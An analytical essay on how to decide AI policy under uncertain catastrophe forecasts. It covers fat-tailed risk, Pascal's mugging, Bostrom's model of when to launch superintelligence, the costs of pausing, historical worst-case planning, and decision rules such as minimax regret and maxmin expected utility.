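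*High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed estimates of warming and damage into a full climate model, and its results fall between the two economists' positions. The results depended strongly on the extremes, but under some plausible assumptions the weight given to future people's welfare still mattered. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that there is no universal rule for when ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies.

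The two also disagreed about how to combine other people's forecasts. Weitzman had averaged 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. In the median study, the chance of more than 6.4 °C of warming was 5%. Nordhaus objected that combining partly independent studies should narrow the range, just as more measurements give a more precise estimate. Weitzman answered that most of the studies were rival models rather than repeated measurements of one thing, and that he would find even a 2% chance disturbing. Which average to use for the AI camps also depends on whether their forecasts are more like rival models or repeated measurements.

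### Pascal's mugging and the case for fanaticism

If a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, tiny chances could determine every decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Suppose Pascal gives the mugger a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping his promise. The mugger then promises a reward worth ten trillion wallets. The expected reward is worth ten wallets, so someone who maximises expected value should hand over the wallet.

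The mugger exploits a fat tail. His trick works only if his promises grow faster than Pascal's trust in them shrinks. If promising ten times as much made him at least ten times less believable, he would gain nothing by raising the offer. Discounting promises that steeply seems reasonable when a stranger can name any number he likes, but it isn't obvious that we should discount every speculative risk the same way.

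Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a certainty of modest value. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that this preference is more reasonable than it sounds, because avoiding it has worse consequences. *Summary*, Harris's short guide to the paper, describes a donor with £1,500 who can either buy mosquito nets that will very probably save a life or support an attempt to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely. The second project is probably physically impossible, but its expected value could still be far higher.

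One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a threshold of around 1 in 2 quadrillion. Another is to cap value, so that beyond some point extra lives count for less and less.

Wilkinson first argues that such proposals require people to refuse attractive trades. A chain of offers might start with saving one life for certain. Each new offer saves ten times as many lives as the one before, with a chance of success only 1% lower in relative terms. Each trade looks good, but after 2,000 of them the chance of success is below 2 in a billion. Anyone who prefers the first offer to the last has to reject at least one trade along the way, or give up the principle that if B is better than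 A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

He also argues that the alternatives make choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. With a threshold, a minute difference in probability can determine whether a chance counts at all. A ceiling on total value can make extra lives count for less when there have already been many good ones, so a donor might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

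Thresholds also have a more practical problem. Suppose a chemical plant could fail in 10,000 independent ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. Someone who applied Buffon's rule to each one separately would ignore them all, even though the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. A sensible threshold has to apply to the combined risk, but then somebody has to decide which risks to combine.

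These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, but a person could reasonably accept them. Refusing one good trade out of 2,000 may seem less absurd than giving the mugger the wallet. An infinite expected value is also of little practical use. If the expected loss is infinite whether or not a government acts, the government can't decide what to do by comparing the two totals.

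### Whether AI catastrophe is a tiny probability

The forecasts in the AI dispute are much larger than the mugger's. The optimists' 0.12% is about 1 in 830, twelve times Buffon's threshold, which was itself very high. An asteroid of the size that hits the Earth once in 100 million years has less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting by 2100, and the optimists consider an AI catastrophe about 1,600 times as likely. Spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, their figure comes to about 1 in 64,000 a year, above the Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 for drowning in a flood.

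The case for taking such a risk seriously also doesn't depend on an astronomical number of future lives. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.12% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 9.6 million lives. In Weitzman's model with a λ of 100, people facing that risk would give up about 11% of their consumption to remove it. The optimists can still have good reasons to spend nothing, as they would in Jones's budget model, where the first dollars buy too little safety at that level of risk. But whether a precaution works is a practical question, which people can discuss without a theory of tiny probabilities.

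In the climate argument, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible disasters on the scale of extreme climate change, and Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement" as a reason to pay attention to tails. Weitzman thought each such danger might need its own analysis, and his test was how much people know about it. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids well because they know about orbits and past collisions. By that test, AI belongs with climate change rather than with asteroids, because nobody has comparable records for AI more capable than humans and the two camps disagree about which past events are relevant.

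The expert panel's forecasts for 2050 also imply a very fat tail. A disaster that kills 800 million people is 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50, but the panel considers it only 31 times less likely (2% against 62%). Under the 1/x² rule, it would be more than 200 trillion times less likely. The comparison is rough, because the smaller event can also qualify through financial damage alone and the experts answered the questions separately. Still, nearly all the expected deaths come from the top of the range. The larger event contributes 16 million, while one that kills 50 contributes 31.

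This doesn't lead to the infinity in the Dismal Theorem if we count only people now alive, because AI can't kill more than about 8 billion people. The expected loss is at most that number multiplied by the probability. Counting future generations as well makes the cap much higher and far less certain, so Weitzman's warning about sensitivity to the cap applies in full.

Pascal's mugging becomes a fair objection in two situations. One is when a person's forecast is much lower than the typical optimist's. The most extreme optimist in the 2023 study began at one in a billion, which gives an expected loss of about eight people now living. An argument that this person should support expensive precautions would have to rely on enormous numbers of future people, or on the chance that the forecast is wrong.

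The other involves small individual contributions, and it affects pessimists too. A decision should depend on how much the action changes the risk, which can be tiny even if the risk itself is 20%. Suppose a charity says that a donation will lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion and that 10^16 future lives are at stake. The expected benefit is 10,000 lives, but no one can check the one-in-a-trillion figure, and if it were one in a quadrillion, the expected benefit would be only ten lives. A national policy that removed a tenth of the optimists' 0.12% risk would lower the risk by about 1 in 8,000, which is still above Buffon's threshold. Donors can reasonably ask for better evidence than the charity's multiplication, such as evidence that the project would work and that many projects like it would together reduce the risk noticeably.

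## Whether the catastrophic losses lie on one side only

With the sea wall, the dangerous mistake was always to build too low. People who reject a middle position on AI usually make a similar assumption, that an unnecessary precaution wastes money and time while a missing one could be catastrophic. But if too much caution can also lead to disaster, a difference in the size of the losses isn't automatically a reason to be more cautious.

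*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, gives both sides of this argument for governments deciding whether to prepare for very powerful AI in the early 2030s. If it arrives then and governments haven't prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and rules may be chaotic. If governments prepare and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they have only paid early for technical staff and ways of testing AI, which are useful anyway.

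On the other side, money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Costly rules favour large companies over start-ups, and limits on openly shared models could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted, so their loss is easy to overlook next to a vivid disaster. The RAND researchers warn that the asymmetry argument can "justify almost any level of precautionary spending", because someone can defend each extra measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

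The case for preparing early is strong for measures such as staffing and testing, because they are fairly cheap. It is much weaker for a long pause or a worldwide ban, which could do great harm.

### What too much caution could cost

The most obvious harm from delaying superintelligence is that medical treatments would arrive later. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths, each year of delay might mean tens of millions of them. The number would be much smaller if clinical trials and slow distribution held the treatments back anyway.

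Precaution could also concentrate power. Enforcing a pause requires the authority to inspect data centres and shut them down, and Bostrom fears that a strong control apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism. If a national pause exempted the armed forces, AI work might move into military programmes with less public oversight.

An international agreement could cause conflict if countries cheat or accuse each other of cheating. How much force the agreement would need depends partly on how likely governments think a catastrophe is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two rival states and finds that each does best to pause once the risk of catastrophe passes a certain threshold. If both governments think the risk is that high, neither has to be forced to pause. But a government that accepts the optimists' forecast would need another reason to pause, and threatening to bomb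 a nuclear power's data centres would create another tail risk.

Finally, a pause could leave people exposed for longer to the misuse of existing AI, and to unrelated dangers such as pandemics, which better AI might help to fight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, its end could bring a sudden and dangerous jump in AI's abilities. A pause that came too early might also make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good.

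Bostrom lists most of these as possibilities and doesn't estimate their probabilities. They show that precaution could cause very large losses, but not that those losses are as likely or as large as the ones it could prevent.

### Bostrom's calculation

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people now alive. The paper surprised some of his readers because he is best known for warning about human extinction.

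In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of disaster, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If success would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%. The model also values a year of life a thousand years from now as highly as a year of life now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's equations give a limit of about 44%, even with the 1,400-year lifespan.

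A more realistic question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching now, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

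The table applies this formula to the two camps' forecasts and their averages. This is only an illustration, since the camps were estimating the probability of a catastrophe by 2100, not the risk of launching superintelligence today.

| Risk of launching now | Safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (optimists) | No delay | No delay | No delay |
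| 1.7% (logarithmic average) | No delay | No delay | 2.5 months |
| 10.06% (linear average) | No delay | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% (pessimists) | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |

In this model, slow safety progress is a reason to launch early, because waiting would achieve little. Very fast progress also keeps the delay short, because researchers soon finish most of the work.

The results are sensitive to assumptions that people could reasonably dispute. When the risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it a year, the best choice in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to launch at once. Adding a 3% discount rate makes the best delay 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

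Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn most once they have the actual system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until it exists and then pausing, typically for months or a few years, before using it widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the same choice between pausing early and pausing late. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained late has less time to go out of date. But a late pause gives no protection from dangers that come before it.

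### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this caveat isn't enough, because politicians and AI executives may treat Bostrom's paper as a guide. He objects that the paper leaves out future generations and what people want. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in return for a substantial chance of everyone dying soon, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

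Requiring consent would itself harm some people. According to Bostrom, the best launch date for old and sick people is generally earlier than for young and healthy people. A majority could therefore impose a delay that many in the minority wouldn't survive.

Leaving out future generations makes a much bigger difference. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. His model therefore treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in five. Anyone who cares about future people would consider the first much worse, because in the second case the survivors could rebuild.

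Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers that could end humanity during a delay. Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the AI risk starts at 20%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Humanity then has the best chance of survival if it waits about 29 years, until the AI risk has fallen to just under 1%. With the same AI risk and rate of progress, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model is eight months.

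Counting future generations greatly strengthens the case for caution, but it doesn't justify waiting for perfect safety. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent "could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity".

### A threshold with losses on both sides

When a precaution can itself cause great harm, the action threshold has to count that harm as part of its cost:

p* = (C + D + qM) / eL

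The precaution is worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe is above p*. C is the precaution's ordinary cost, D is the expected loss from delay, and q is the chance that the precaution causes a separate disaster of size M. In the denominator, e is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and L is the loss in the catastrophe.

Suppose a one-year worldwide pause would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive, and that its ordinary harms, such as lost output, would be as bad as 800,000 deaths. If the risk is 1.7%, the logarithmic average, the pause saves 13.6 million lives in expectation and is clearly worthwhile.

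Now suppose that, if all went well, AI would soon prevent half of the world's 62 million yearly deaths. The delay would then lead to up to 31 million deaths, more than twice as many as the pause would prevent, which reverses the advice. The table shows how the threshold rises as more of the pause's harms are included. In the last two rows, the pause also has a 3% chance of causing a war that kills a billion people.

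| Costs included | Expected cost in lives | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary costs only | 0.8 million | 0.1% |
| Plus delay, if AI would prevent half of deaths | 31.8 million | 4% |
| Plus the risk of war | 61.8 million | 7.7% |
| The same, if AI would prevent all deaths | 92.8 million | 11.6% |

In the first row, even the optimists, at 0.12%, should support the pause. In the last row, someone who accepts the linear average of 10.06% should oppose it, and only the pessimists should still support it.

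The thresholds would be lower if each death were weighted by the years of life lost, because most people who die in a given year are old. This might not hold if AI could give them centuries more. Counting future people would also lower the thresholds. Adding one future generation as large as the present one would halve the last threshold to 5.8%, and the linear average would favour the pause again. The harm from delay can therefore outweigh a risk of extinction, but whether it does depends on estimates that the two camps would dispute.

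### Two cases of worst-case reasoning

Governments have planned for worst cases before, and sometimes the plans did great damage.

In the mid-1960s, American intelligence badly underestimated how many long-range nuclear missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, and even the more pessimistic Air Force expected only 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. An average of the two forecasts would also have been far too low.

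Critics began to suspect that the official estimates of the Soviet threat were still too complacent. In 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, study the same secret information and write a rival assessment in twelve weeks. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states openly that its members were known to take "a more somber view" of the threat.

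Team B assumed that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that economic difficulties wouldn't restrain their military spending. When American intelligence found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines, Team B considered this ominous, and no evidence can reassure people who reason this way.

Most of Team B's specific claims were wrong. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also expected mobile defences against missiles, which never appeared. The Soviet leadership had recently slowed its military spending.

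Team B also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. This added to fears of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a surprise attack could destroy most of America's land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared the American estimates with Soviet archives. American intelligence thought that half the warheads on the improved missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Soviet tests, the distance was about 400 metres, and the missiles were never able to carry out such an attack.

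The United States responded to these fears with new missiles, the MX and Trident II, and eventually with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on Team B. Podvig thinks its conclusions influenced later intelligence estimates, while the CIA history finds that it changed them little. But the case does show that a frightening assumption about an opponent isn't necessarily the cautious one, since it can increase the danger of war if it leads to an arms race between nuclear powers.

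The second case began in November 2001, when intelligence officers told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

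A 1% chance of losing a city justifies a great deal of effort, as the threshold rule also implies. But treating 1% as 100% multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. If a nuclear attack would do $1 trillion of damage, preventing a 1% chance of it is worth up to $10 billion, whereas Cheney's rule would justify spending up to the full $1 trillion.

No evidence emerged that the scientists had given al-Qaeda a weapon. Suskind argues that the same reasoning helped lead to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified mainly by the danger of Iraqi chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed nearly 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and al-Qaeda built a powerful branch in Iraq after the invasion.

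The doctrine can't fully explain the decision to invade, because Cheney and others said publicly that they had no doubt Iraq had the weapons. But the invasion also had at least a 1% chance of going disastrously wrong. If the government had treated that chance as a certainty too, the doctrine would have ruled out both invading Iraq and leaving it alone.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to the precautionary principle in general. In its strong form, the principle requires regulation whenever an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that delays a new drug until it is certainly safe leaves patients untreated, and one that approves it quickly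 exposes them to side effects.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear new dangers more than familiar ones, and to mind losing what they have more than missing a possible gain. In the AI debate, some people imagine a hostile superintelligence and forget the patients who might die waiting for a cure if AI is delayed, while others do the opposite.

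Applied to AI, the strong principle would forbid racing ahead because AI might kill everyone, and forbid a global ban because it might lead to tyranny or war. A halfway policy has the same problem, since a weakly enforced pause could delay treatments and provoke conflict while doing little to prevent a catastrophe.

The objection works against rules based on only one kind of harm, but not against precautions that someone has compared with the alternatives. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle for catastrophic risks, under which the downsides of precaution also count.

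### Keeping the choice open

One reply to Sunstein is that some mistakes can't be corrected. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this matters even to someone who cares only about average results.

Suppose a town can dam a valley that is equally likely to be ordinary or to contain something irreplaceable. The dam would make $100 million in the first case and lose $80 million in the second, so building now has an expected value of $10 million. If the town instead waited ten years for a survey to settle the question, the possible profit would fall to $70 million, but the town would build only if the valley was ordinary. Waiting is therefore worth half of $70 million, or $35 million. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

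This supports caution about AI, because people can end a pause and build superintelligence later, but they can't undo extinction. But a pause has option value only if people learn something from it. If the town could learn nothing about the valley from the survey, it should build now. Judging by the 2023 study, events before 2030 are unlikely to bring the camps much closer together. A short pause may therefore do little to show which camp is right, although researchers could still use the time to make AI safer.

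Delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during it. A temporary ban of 60 years would outlast most people now over 40.

### Whether controls can become permanent

The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that measures against climate change can be irreversible too, because a company can't recover the money it has spent on pollution controls. With AI, the controls themselves might last. Bostrom imagines people who agree that superintelligence should come eventually but always find a reason to postpone it when the date arrives. Under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, no country could develop superintelligence and show the others that it was safe.

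Some past restrictions were eased quickly, and others lasted for decades. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and resumed most of them under safety rules after a conference in 1975. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and the ban lasted more than fifty years.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters. If a planned two-year pause has a 5% chance of turning into a century-long ban, the expected delay is 6.9 years rather than two. If enforcement gave a government lasting control over everyone else, the loss could be far greater than the delay alone. Still, later generations could overthrow a government or repeal a ban, but no one could undo extinction. Irreversibility therefore still favours caution for those who value the distant future, but less decisively than it would if the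 choice were simply between a pause and extinction.

The type of pause also matters. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading developer voluntarily slows down while it is ahead. This needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is at most a few months ahead, so the pause least likely to become permanent may also be too short to make AI much safer.

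## Rules for choosing without an agreed probability

An action threshold is useful only to someone who has a probability to compare it with, and some people think nobody has one for AI catastrophe. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the mistake of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine.

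Alexander was replying to Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thought people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it could all hold together.

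Alexander tests this reasoning on a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, from trade to religious converts, and conclude that the chance of their killing everyone is only 1%. But a more inventive person could list two hundred harmless possibilities and get below 0.5%. Alexander doesn't think the historical record settles the matter either, because people can find precedents for both sides.

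Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can come true. Alexander bases his own forecast of a 33% chance of extinction on reasoning about AI, and he asks Cowen for a reasoned number too.

Alexander's version of Cowen's argument leaves out an important part, Cowen's comparison of the available policies. Cowen expected the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that the stability of recent decades is ending whatever anyone does, so an "ongoing stasis" isn't available. Since every course is uncertain, he preferred one that could bring immense benefits. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also argued that worried people are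 too willing to give the state more power. These claims could be right even if nobody can forecast AI's effects.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, finds that opponents of AI regulation use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action. This is a fallacy because it goes straight from ignorance to a policy, without considering what that policy would do in each possible future. Arguing for a ban because the risk is unknown makes the same mistake.

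### Four policies in two futures

The table gives invented losses for four AI policies. In the benign future, powerful AI is easy to control, so restrictions only waste money and delay its benefits. In the dangerous future, AI does great harm unless restrictions prevent it. The adaptive policy starts with light rules and close monitoring and becomes stricter if certain warning signs appear.

| Policy | Loss in the benign future | Loss in the dangerous future |
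|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 100 |
| Half measures | 10 | 70 |
| Strict limits | 30 | 30 |
| Adaptive policy | 8 | 40 |

Half measures are easy to reject because the adaptive policy does better in both futures. Decision theorists say that it dominates them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports a near-consensus that people should discard dominated options first. There is no such agreement about how to choose among the rest. The paper quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

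Half measures are still worth following through the calculations, because a government may have no adaptive policy that works.

If the probability of the dangerous future is p, the expected losses are:

- Light rules: 100p
- Half measures: 10 + 60p
- Strict limits: 30
- Adaptive policy: 8 + 32p

Light rules are best when p is below about 11.8%, the adaptive policy is best from there to about 69%, and strict limits are best above that. Without the adaptive policy, half measures are best only between 25% and 33%. The linear average of the two camps' forecasts is 10.06%, so someone who adopts it should choose light rules here.

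These switching points depend on the invented losses. If light rules led to a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 in the dangerous future, the adaptive policy would become better than light rules once the probability of that future passed 0.8%.

### The smallest worst loss

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule that needs no probabilities. Under this rule, one chooses the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. The worst losses are 100 for light rules, 70 for half measures, 30 for strict limits and 40 for the adaptive policy, so the rule selects strict limits.

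The rule would still select them if the adaptive policy cost nothing in the benign future and 31 in the dangerous one, because it puts saving a single unit in the worst case ahead of any saving elsewhere.

The rule can also lead people to ignore good evidence. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) discusses this objection, which the statistician Leonard Savage raised in the 1950s. Suppose a free test could identify the true future 95% of the time. A government could adopt light rules after a reassuring result and strict limits after an alarming one. Its expected loss would be 1.5 in the benign future and 33.5 in the dangerous one, where the test would occasionally give false reassurance. Because strict limits alone would limit the loss to 30, a government following Wald's rule would ignore the test and impose them.

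### The smallest regret

Savage suggested looking at regret instead, the gap between a choice's result and the best result available in the future that occurs. The lowest possible loss is 0 in the benign future and 30 in the dangerous one. Subtracting these from the losses in the first table gives the regrets.

| Policy | Regret in the benign future | Regret in the dangerous future | Largest regret |
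|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Half measures | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Strict limits | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Adaptive policy | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The adaptive policy has the smallest maximum regret by a wide margin. It would keep this advantage as long as its loss in the dangerous future stayed below 60. Keeping the loss that low depends on the government spotting the danger and reacting in time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, many useful preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts of AI progress are right.

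Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend Savage's rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their choices afterwards. The rule also lets researchers compare policies without deciding how likely each theory is to be right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to 100 models of the climate and the economy. The researchers average over uncertain numbers within each model, but not across the models, because there is no strong consensus on how likely each one is to be correct. Choosing by regret in this way favours faster cuts in emissions.

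A weakness of the rule is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose there is no adaptive policy, so strict limits win with a largest regret of 30. Then someone proposes subsidising a race to build powerful AI, which would bring a gain of 20 in the benign future and a loss of 200 in the dangerous one. That gain becomes the best result in the benign future, which raises the largest regret for strict limits to 50. The largest regret for half measures stays at 40, so half measures now win. This resembles the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the middle one. Someone who wanted half measures could therefore help them win by proposing a reckless policy.

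### How regret can lead to the midpoint

With two options, minimising regret can lead to the same choice as splitting the difference. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows this for a planner who knows how well the present policy works but has only a range for its replacement. Suppose an old drug cures 50 patients in 100, and a new one cures somewhere between 30 and 90. Keeping the old drug could mean up to 40 missed cures, while switching could mean up to 20, so the planner should switch. Someone who assumed that the new drug cures 60, the midpoint of its range, would also switch.

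Wald's rule would keep the old drug, and further trials wouldn't change that unless they ruled out its being the better one.

The same reasoning gives an unexpected defence of the linear average. Suppose an official is prepared to believe only that the risk of an AI catastrophe lies between the two camps' forecasts, 0.12% and 20%. A precaution costs C and would completely prevent a loss of L. If C is between 0.12% and 20% of L:

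1. Taking the precaution causes the most regret if the risk is 0.12%. The regret is then C − 0.0012L.
2. Refusing it causes the most regret if the risk is 20%. The regret is then 0.20L − C.
3. The two are equal when C is 10.06% of L, so the official should take any precaution that costs less than that.

Linear pooling gives the same threshold, but the official reaches it without assuming that the camps are equally reliable, or even that either is right. The answer still depends only on the ends of the range, so a pessimist who exaggerates can change it.

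A planner can sometimes do better by dividing people between two options than by giving everyone the same one. Manski's *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* studies when it makes sense to treat similar people differently. For example, a hospital might have an old drug that cures 50 in 100 patients and a new one that could cure either 90 or 30. If two-thirds of patients get the new drug, the regret (the cures lost compared with giving everyone the better drug) is about 13 per 100 patients in either case. If everyone gets the new drug, the regret could be 20. The hospital can also change the shares as results come in, which Manski (2025) calls "adaptive diversification" in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*.

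### Weighting the best and worst cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between hoping for the best and preparing for the worst. M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains the rule, which takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst results. For losses, the score is

score = w × largest loss + (1 − w) × smallest loss

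This method picks the option with the lowest score, where w is the weight on the worst case. If w is 1, this is Wald's rule. If w is 0, only the best case counts, and the method picks light rules.

Hurwicz's rule also splits the difference, but between attitudes rather than policies. With equal weights on hope and fear, the scores are 50 for light rules, 40 for half measures, 30 for strict limits and 24 for the adaptive policy, where lower is better. Someone with those weights should therefore choose the adaptive policy, or strict limits if it isn't available, over half measures.

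In this example, w has the same effect as a probability because no policy does better in the dangerous future than in the benign one. The recommended policy therefore still changes at 11.8% and 69%. People who couldn't agree on p now have to agree on w, which may be harder, because evidence about AI can change a forecast but can't show how much weight someone should put on the worst case.

With more than two futures, the rule ignores everything between the best result and the worst. M-Phi shows that this follows from assumptions that look harmless. Suppose there are three futures and nobody has probabilities for them. Policy A loses 100 only in the third, while Policy B loses 100 in both the first and second but nothing in the third. The rule ranks the two policies equally because both have a best result of zero and a worst result of a 100 loss.

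1. A and B each treat the first two futures alike, so merging those futures into one shouldn't affect the comparison.
2. After the merger, each policy loses 100 in one future and nothing in the other. Without probabilities there is no reason to prefer either, so A and B are equally good.
3. For the same reason, it shouldn't matter which futures B's losses fall in. A third policy, C, which loses 100 in the second and third futures, is therefore as good as B, and so as good as A.

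But A is better than C, because it does better in the second future and equally well in the other two. Someone who refuses to weigh the futures can therefore be indifferent between a policy and another that dominates it. One reader of the post concluded that people who won't assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the cases in between.

### Judging by a range of probabilities

Many people can't settle on a single probability but can rule some out. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. He recommends working out the consequences of the whole range of credible assumptions instead of picking one.

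*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; final version 1989) gives a rule for using such a range. It begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. People tend to have no favourite colour in either urn, but they would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture.

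No single probability can explain this. If people thought black was less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, they should want to bet on red there. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the least favourable one. If someone thinks the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60% black, a bet on either colour has an expected value of $40 in the worst case, so they prefer the known urn, where a bet is worth $50.

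They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if following this rule. One condition is that a mixture of two equally good bets must be at least as good as either. In the unknown urn, putting half the stake on each colour guarantees $50, which is better than the $40 minimum for betting on one. This favours hedging, which is a kind of middle option.

For losses, the rule is to find each policy's highest expected loss across the range of probabilities and choose the policy with the lowest one. If the range runs from the optimists' 0.12% to the pessimists' 20%, the highest expected losses are 20 for light rules, 22 for half measures, 30 for strict limits and 14.4 for the adaptive policy, so the adaptive policy is best under this rule.

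The optimists' forecast had no effect on that result, because no policy in the table has a higher expected loss at 0.12% than at 20%. If one more person forecast 90%, the rule would recommend strict limits. The optimists' forecast would matter more if strict limits did most of their damage in the benign future, for instance by delaying cures, because 0.12% would then be the least favourable forecast for those limits.

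Before turning to the worst forecast, the two camps can check which choices every forecast in the range supports. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. At every probability from 0.12% to 20%, the adaptive policy beats half measures and strict limits. The camps can therefore agree to reject those two and need only choose between light rules and the adaptive policy.

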